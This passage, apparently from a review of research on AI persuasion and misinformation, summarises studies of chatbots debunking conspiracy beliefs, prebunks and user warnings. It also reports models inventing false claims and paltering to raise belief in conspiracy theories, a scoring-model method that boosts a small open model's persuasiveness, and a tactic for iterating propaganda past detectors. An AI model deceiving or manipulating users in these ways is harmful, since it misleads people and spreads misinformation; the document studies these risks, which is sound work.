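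The model was most persuasive when instructed to offer facts and evidence. This moved opinion by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 when it was instructed simply to be as persuasive as possible. Telling it to appeal to the listener's moral values worked less well than the simple instruction, as did telling it to use deep canvassing, a method in which campaigners draw out voters' own experiences without judging them.

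The researchers then counted 466,769 checkable claims in the conversations. Each additional claim was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion, and the amount of information accounted for 44% of the differences in persuasion between set-ups. They did not vary the number of claims on its own, so some other feature of fact-filled replies could explain part of the link.

Accuracy tended to fall as persuasion rose. Overall, 81% of the claims were accurate, but accuracy for the March 2025 version of GPT-4o fell from 78% to 62% when it was instructed to use information. The table shows four other changes in percentage points.

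| Change | Persuasion | Share of claims that were accurate |
|---|---|---|
| Using the March 2025 version of GPT-4o instead of the August 2024 one | +3.5 | −12.5 |
| Llama models: sending the reply that a second model predicts will persuade most | +2.3 | −2.2 |
| Llama models: fine-tuning on persuasive conversations | +0.3 (possibly chance) | +4.9 |
| Largest Llama model: an instruction to invent information | −0.7 (possibly chance) | −2.5 |

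The last row suggests that the false claims are more a by-product of persuasion than its cause. A model pushed to produce more evidence probably runs out of good evidence. The researchers estimate that a model with every setting chosen for maximum effect would move opinion by 15.9 points, or 26.1 points among people who disagreed at the start. It would make about 22 claims per conversation, 30% of them inaccurate.

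### What a technique detector would miss

A detector trained on loaded language and appeals to fear would miss much of this. None of the 23 techniques in the newer labelling scheme describes a polite reply containing 22 relevant claims, seven of them wrong. The closest technique is card stacking, the selective use of facts, but Da San Martino and colleagues left it out of their list. The finding also fits the Google DeepMind study, in which manipulative cues only weakly predicted whether people changed their minds.

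Hackenburg and colleagues did not run such a detector on their conversations, so the size of the gap is unknown. Emotional wording may also matter more in a social media feed, where a post has a second or two to catch someone's attention. The study's participants were paid and talked for nine minutes on average, which few people would do with a political chatbot at home.

Software has to check claims to catch this kind of persuasion. The researchers checked them with a version of GPT-4o that could search the web, and its accuracy scores correlated at 0.84 with those of professional fact-checkers. A model that explains a suspicious article should do something similar, and should not treat a calm tone as a sign that the article is reliable.

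### Persuasion from a small open-weight model

The second row of the table matters most for suppression. Hackenburg and colleagues trained a scoring model on 56,283 conversations to predict how much each reply would change the listener's mind. At every turn, the persuading model wrote at least 12 possible replies and sent the one with the highest score. They report in their preprint that this raised the effect of the eight-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 from about 6 points to 9, making it at least as persuasive as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o.

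If one company's model refuses to produce a narrative or has forgotten it, a propagandist can use a small model that anyone can download. Suppressing the narrative in the company's model still stops that model from spreading it to the company's own users, but does little to reduce the total supply of persuasive text.

The attack is harder than running a model on a laptop, though. The scoring model was GPT-4o, a large closed model, fine-tuned on data from tens of thousands of conversations with paid participants. A government could afford that, unlike a lone conspiracy theorist. But most of the cost falls on whoever builds the first scoring model, and others could use a leaked or published copy.

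### Dialogues that reduce belief in conspiracy theories

*Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2024) provided early evidence that a model can also talk people out of a narrative. Participants described a conspiracy theory they believed and their reasons for believing it. GPT-4 Turbo summarised the belief in one statement, and participants rated it from 0 (definitely false) to 100 (definitely true). They rated it again after a three-round conversation in which the model responded to their reasons with evidence. A control group talked to the model about something else.

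Belief in the conspiracy theory discussed with the model fell by about 20%, and the effect was still there two months later. Belief in conspiracy theories that the conversation had not covered fell too. A professional fact-checker rated 99.2% of the model's claims true and the rest misleading, according to Scimex's *EXPERT REACTION*.

In 2026 *Science* attached an expression of concern to the paper, which it had published. Phelan explains in *Editorial Expression of Concern on 2024 Research Article* that the researchers had applied their screening criteria inconsistently and that a coding error had added stray rows to the public dataset. Costello and colleagues released corrected data in September 2026, which cover 2,044 believers instead of the original 2,190, and the reduction is still about 20%. Brendan Nyhan, a political scientist at Dartmouth College, told Retraction Watch that he and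 his students had reproduced the results in two independent experiments (*Science flags paper that found AI chatbots help debunk conspiracy theories*). That matters because most of the other trials come from overlapping teams that include Costello, Pennycook or Rand.

The method also works on beliefs tied to prejudice. Rand's *AI dialogues reduce belief in antisemitic conspiracy theories and antisemitism* summarises a trial with 1,224 Americans who endorsed an antisemitic conspiracy theory. Talking to Claude 3.5 Sonnet substantially reduced their belief in such theories, and those who began with an unfavourable view of Jews came to see them more favourably.

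### Which part of the dialogue does the work

People who talk with an AI might change their minds because of the evidence it presents, because they trust it to be neutral, or because a patient conversation makes them less defensive. *Just the Facts* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2026) separated these explanations by changing one feature of the dialogue at a time.

| Experiment | Version | Average fall in belief (points) |
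|---|---|---|
| 1: GPT-4, 1,290 people | Standard dialogue | 10.9 |
| | Model told to inform, without trying to persuade | 11.6 |
| | Replies about half as long | 13.8 |
| | Participants told it was a debate | 11.9 |
| | Participants told that the AI would try to change their minds | 9.1 |
| | Model told to persuade without evidence or reasoned argument | 3.8 |
| 2: GPT-5.2, 903 people | Standard dialogue | 14.6 |
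| | One tailored message, no dialogue | 11.8 |
| | Dialogue about an unrelated topic | 1.4 |

Removing the facts was the only change that clearly weakened the effect. In the first experiment, 16.5% of participants who had leaned towards believing the theory leaned against it after the standard dialogue, compared with 5.7% after the dialogue without facts. The experiment could reliably detect only differences of at least six or seven points, so some of the other changes may have had smaller effects. The model without facts also told more stories and talked more about the harm that conspiracy theories do, so its instructions changed more than its use of facts.

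The shorter replies contained about a third fewer claims and worked at least as well. This qualifies the finding that more claims persuade more, because a few claims that answer a person's actual reasons may be enough. A single message may have done so well here because it responded to what the participant had just written.

A model that only informed people did as well as one that tried to persuade them. This is probably the paper's most useful result for developers who worry about letting a chatbot argue people out of their opinions. A parent who asks about vaccines can get a full answer from a model that aims only to explain the evidence, and that answer should be no less effective.

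### Why the model has to know the narrative

A parent who believes that vaccines cause autism may mention the 1998 study, the rise in diagnoses, the CDC's revised page and a boy who stopped speaking after a vaccination. To answer, a model has to know that the study was fraudulent, what else could explain the rise, what the CDC changed and why the timing is misleading. Another parent will give different reasons that the same rebuttal won't address, so the model needs to know the narrative in about as much detail as its believers do.

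A model that has lost this detail through filtering or unlearning would be much like the model without facts in *Just the Facts*. That model still told people their theory was false, but belief fell by only 3.8 points. A model trained to refuse would offer even less of a rebuttal.

Studies of other ways to reduce conspiracy beliefs have had similar results. Stasielowicz's *The effectiveness of interventions addressing conspiracy beliefs* pooled 273 results from 27,996 people. Examining a theory's own dates, timelines and numbers worked better than encouraging general scepticism, and offering another explanation of the events also helped, according to PsyPost's *Data from 28000 people reveals which conspiracy debunking strategies tend to work*.

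Talking to an AI model can reduce belief in conspiracy theories about recent events, even when few facts are known. For *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models*, Costello, Rabb and colleagues (2026) recruited 472 people within days of the attempt to assassinate Donald Trump in July 2024, and 1,042 after the assassination of the activist Charlie Kirk in September 2025. Talking to a model reduced belief by about 7 points compared with a conversation on another topic, and by about 6 compared with reading a list of the known facts.

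The effect was roughly half that of GPT-5.2 on older theories, although the people, events and models all differed. Very little was known about Trump's attacker. The model relied less on evidence than it does with older theories, and more on asking questions and pointing out that gaps in the record are not signs of a plot. Belief in the conspiracy theories fell, but trust in the official explanation did not measurably rise.

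The evidence is mixed on whether such conversations protect people against the next conspiracy theory. Two months later, after a second apparent attempt on Trump's life, people who had talked to the model had about half the odds of believing that most people would never learn the truth about that attempt. A similar follow-up to the Kirk experiment, about an attack on a Michigan church, found no effect on belief in theories about that attack, though general belief in conspiracies was about 3 points lower.

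Where good sources exist, a search tool or a library of fact-checks could supply the knowledge, so it would not have to be in the model's parameters. The model would still need enough background to know what to look up.

### The same models can argue the other way

*AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments on whether truth has any natural advantage in persuasion. In these experiments, 3,996 Americans each named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, and a model then argued for or against it. The researchers allowed the models to lie in all but the third experiment. The table gives the changes in belief, in points, and the share of the models' main claims that were false when they argued for the theory.

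| Model | Belief raised by | Belief lowered by | False claims when raising belief |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o with safeguards removed | 13.6 | 12.1 | 26.5% |
| GPT-4o as sold | 11.9 | 12.9 | 22.8% |
| GPT-4o told to be accurate | 4.6 | 11.0 | 5.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 23.2 | 17.1 | 40.7% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 16.1 | 25.3 | 88.6% |
| Grok 4 | 20.9 | 18.5 | 82.1% |

On average, the models were about as good at raising belief as at lowering it. OpenAI's safeguards made no clear difference to GPT-4o, which complied with the request 97% of the time. People also could not tell that they were being misled. In the first experiment, they rated the arguments for the theory as stronger and more informative than those against it, and their trust in AI rose more after a model had misled them.

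More than four fifths of Grok's and Gemini's claims were false (last column), yet both models persuaded people. A model may therefore not need true facts, or even a narrative's actual details, to spread it. A model that had forgotten the vaccine narrative could still invent a study and a whistleblower for anyone who typed in the claim. Because a sound rebuttal needs real facts, forgetting could damage a model's ability to refute a narrative more than its ability to promote one. This is an inference, because every model in the experiment had its knowledge intact.

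Other results are more encouraging. After the first experiment, a second conversation corrected the false claims, and belief fell by 19 points, to about 6 points below where it had started. Arguments against a theory moved 16% of people by at least 40 points, compared with 7% for arguments in favour. However, the corrections came within minutes, and someone who talks to a dishonest chatbot in ordinary life may never receive one.

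The difference was larger for what people said they would post. Across the four newest models, arguments against a theory cut the proportion of participants willing to share a post supporting it by 24 percentage points and raised the proportion willing to post against it by 22. Arguments for a theory raised willingness to post in support by 9 points at most, and even that could be due to chance. People seem more careful about what they say publicly than what they believe privately. The researchers measured only intentions, because asking people to publish conspiracy theories would have been unethical.

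### What an accuracy requirement does

The third row of the table shows the effect of adding an instruction to use only accurate and truthful arguments. The instruction cut the rise in belief by roughly two thirds but left the debunking dialogue about as effective as before.

When the model was supposed to promote a theory, it did not do so in about 15% of conversations, often because it began listing accurate facts and ended up arguing against the theory. These conversations lowered belief by 14 points, which explains part of the reduction. When the model did argue for the theory, its effect was 64% of the usual size.

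The remaining effect came mostly from paltering, which means misleading people with true statements. For example, a model can say that childhood vaccination and autism diagnoses both rose over the same decades without mentioning that doctors widened the definition of autism. In the first two experiments, where GPT-4o lacked the instruction, even the most accurate quarter of the conversations raised belief by about 11 points. Neither checking each claim nor counting emotional words would catch this. Readers need to know what the argument leaves out, and only a model that knows the subject can tell them.

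The instruction also works only if the model can tell true claims from false ones, which is another reason not to remove its knowledge of disputed subjects. Propagandists write their own instructions, so to stop them a developer would have to train the same restraint into the model. GPT-5.2 shows that this is possible. When Costello, Pelrine and colleagues told it to promote a theory, it complied in 21% of conversations and argued against the theory in 63%, and belief in the theory fell by 14 points on average. The other three companies' models, tested at the same time with the same instructions, complied 88% to 97% of the time. All four models now have successors, which may behave differently.

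### Prebunks written by AI

Debunking dialogues reach people who already believe misinformation, but models can also write prebunks for people who haven't seen it yet. Human experts usually write prebunks, and rumours tend to spread faster than the experts can work.

Linegar, Sinclair and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Generalizable AI-Assisted Misinformation Inoculation*, tested AI-written prebunks on 4,293 registered American voters before the 2024 election. They gave a model an article promoting a rumour, such as the hacking of voting machines, together with official answers to common questions about election security. The model wrote a short article that warned of the rumour and refuted it. Participants read either this article or an AI-written one about remote work, and then a human-written article arguing for the rumour.

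Belief in the rumour, on a scale from 0 to 10, rose from 4.89 to 5.32 in the control group and fell from 4.85 to 4.78 among those who had read the prebunk. The prebunk therefore cancelled the effect of the misinformation but hardly reduced existing belief. The difference of about half a point between the groups shrank over the next week but did not disappear. People who read the prebunk also became more confident in true facts about elections, which suggests it did more than make them suspicious. Their confidence in the national vote count was 0.19 points higher than the control group's at first, but not clearly higher a week later.

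Articles that humans had reviewed worked no better than those the model wrote alone. Humans still contributed to both, because the researchers had kept revising the instructions until the articles needed no more editing. After that, the model could handle new rumours without further help.

This set-up requires the model to read and restate a false narrative, which a model trained to refuse might not do. Linegar and colleagues supplied both the rumour and the facts, so the model did not need to have learned the rumour in pretraining. A filtered model could probably write such a prebunk too, if someone had already collected the evidence.

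*Intervention in Health Misinformation Using Large Language Models* (Malek, Griffin and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that automates more of the process for COVID-19. The system detects misinformation, identifies its theme and returns a prepared refutation of that theme. It classified 98% of test texts correctly, but the researchers ran it only on existing datasets and did not measure whether the refutations changed anyone's beliefs.

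### Warning people about a persuasive AI

The misinformation in the election trial was a fixed article written by a human. A chatbot can answer objections and produce new claims for as long as the user keeps talking, so a prebunk against one rumour may protect less well against a chatbot. Warning people about the chatbot itself is a more general defence.

Orchinik and Rand (2026), in *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, tested a warning, a few sentences long, that language models can sound confident without being accurate or balanced, can be instructed to persuade or manipulate, and may present only one side of an issue. In one experiment, 1,992 Americans discussed housing policy with GPT-4.1. In the other, 1,216 each discussed one of 15 political questions with Grok 4.5. The model nearly always argued against the participant's initial view.

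In the pooled results of both experiments, the warning reduced the change in people's views by 48% (plus or minus about 11 percentage points), or about 2 points on a 100-point scale. Telling people which side the model would take had no measurable additional effect. Neither experiment included a group that no model tried to persuade, so some of the change in the control group may have come from people with extreme views drifting back towards the middle. If so, the warning removed more than half of the real persuasion.

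This seems to conflict with *Just the Facts*, in which telling people that the AI would try to change their minds made no clear difference. The data make it unlikely that this warning halved the AI's effect, though they don't entirely rule it out. The warning only disclosed the AI's aim, while the other warning also gave people a reason to doubt what the AI told them. The beliefs differed as well. Political questions usually have reasonable arguments on both sides, so people can discount an argument they suspect is selective. Specific evidence that a particular theory is false may be harder to discount.

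The trial did not test whether the warning makes people resist a misleading chatbot more than an honest one, because the model was always trying to persuade. That comparison matters most to someone who wants people to become better judges. If the warning also halved the effect of a debunking dialogue, a 13-point fall in belief would shrink to between 6 and 7 points, and the parent with doubts about vaccines would lose much of the benefit of an accurate answer. Orchinik and Rand list the effect on beneficial persuasion as a question for future work. It is reassuring that the warning did not clearly reduce people's trust in AI in general, because the debunking dialogues worked somewhat less well on people who distrusted AI.

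A tool for checking answers might help people judge claims better than a warning would, because it gives them a reason to accept accurate claims as well as to reject false ones. *Chatty chatbots can mislead users, but verification tools help, researchers find* (McVerry, 2026) reports a Penn State study in which people trusted a chatbot more when it was more conversational, even if its information was badly wrong. Verification tools helped them become more sceptical, but that alone does not show that they became more accurate.

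### Whether learning to explain manipulation teaches a model to manipulate

A model that can explain why the story of the boy convinces people might also write a more convincing one. None of the persuasion studies described here tests this directly. Researchers could do so by training one copy of a model to explain manipulation techniques, giving another copy the same amount of unrelated training, and comparing how much each changes people's beliefs.

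The closest evidence for the objection is a scoring model that Hackenburg and colleagues built. It had learned only to judge which replies would persuade, but it still made other models more persuasive. The ability to recognise something can therefore be used to produce it, by writing many versions and keeping the best.

But that model learned from measured changes in people's opinions, while a model that explains techniques learns from labels, which can show that a sentence appeals to fear but not whether the appeal works. In the same study, models told to follow established persuasion strategies were often less persuasive than models told to offer information, and fine-tuning on persuasive conversations brought no clear gain. General models can also use these techniques already. GPT-4o wrote propaganda on request without being trained to explain it, and removing its safeguards did not make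 it clearly better at promoting conspiracy theories. Training a model to explain techniques would probably add little to what a propagandist can get now.

A more specific danger is that propagandists could use the explaining model to evade detection. A propagandist could write a dozen versions of a vaccine post, ask the model what is wrong with each, and publish the one that draws the least criticism. That version would get past detectors that rely on the same labels, though it would not necessarily persuade more people. A developer of a closed model could watch for users who submit many variants of one text, but nobody would see these submissions if the model were open-weight.

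The objection also assumes that a model that can explain a narrative will promote it, but GPT-5.2 is a counterexample. In *Just the Facts*, it lowered belief in conspiracy theories by 14.6 points, so it had detailed knowledge of them, yet it usually refused to argue for them or argued against them. The developer of a closed model can keep the knowledge and train the model not to misuse it. Other people can remove that training from an open-weight model without removing the knowledge, so its developer should run the direct test on a copy without safeguards before releasing it.
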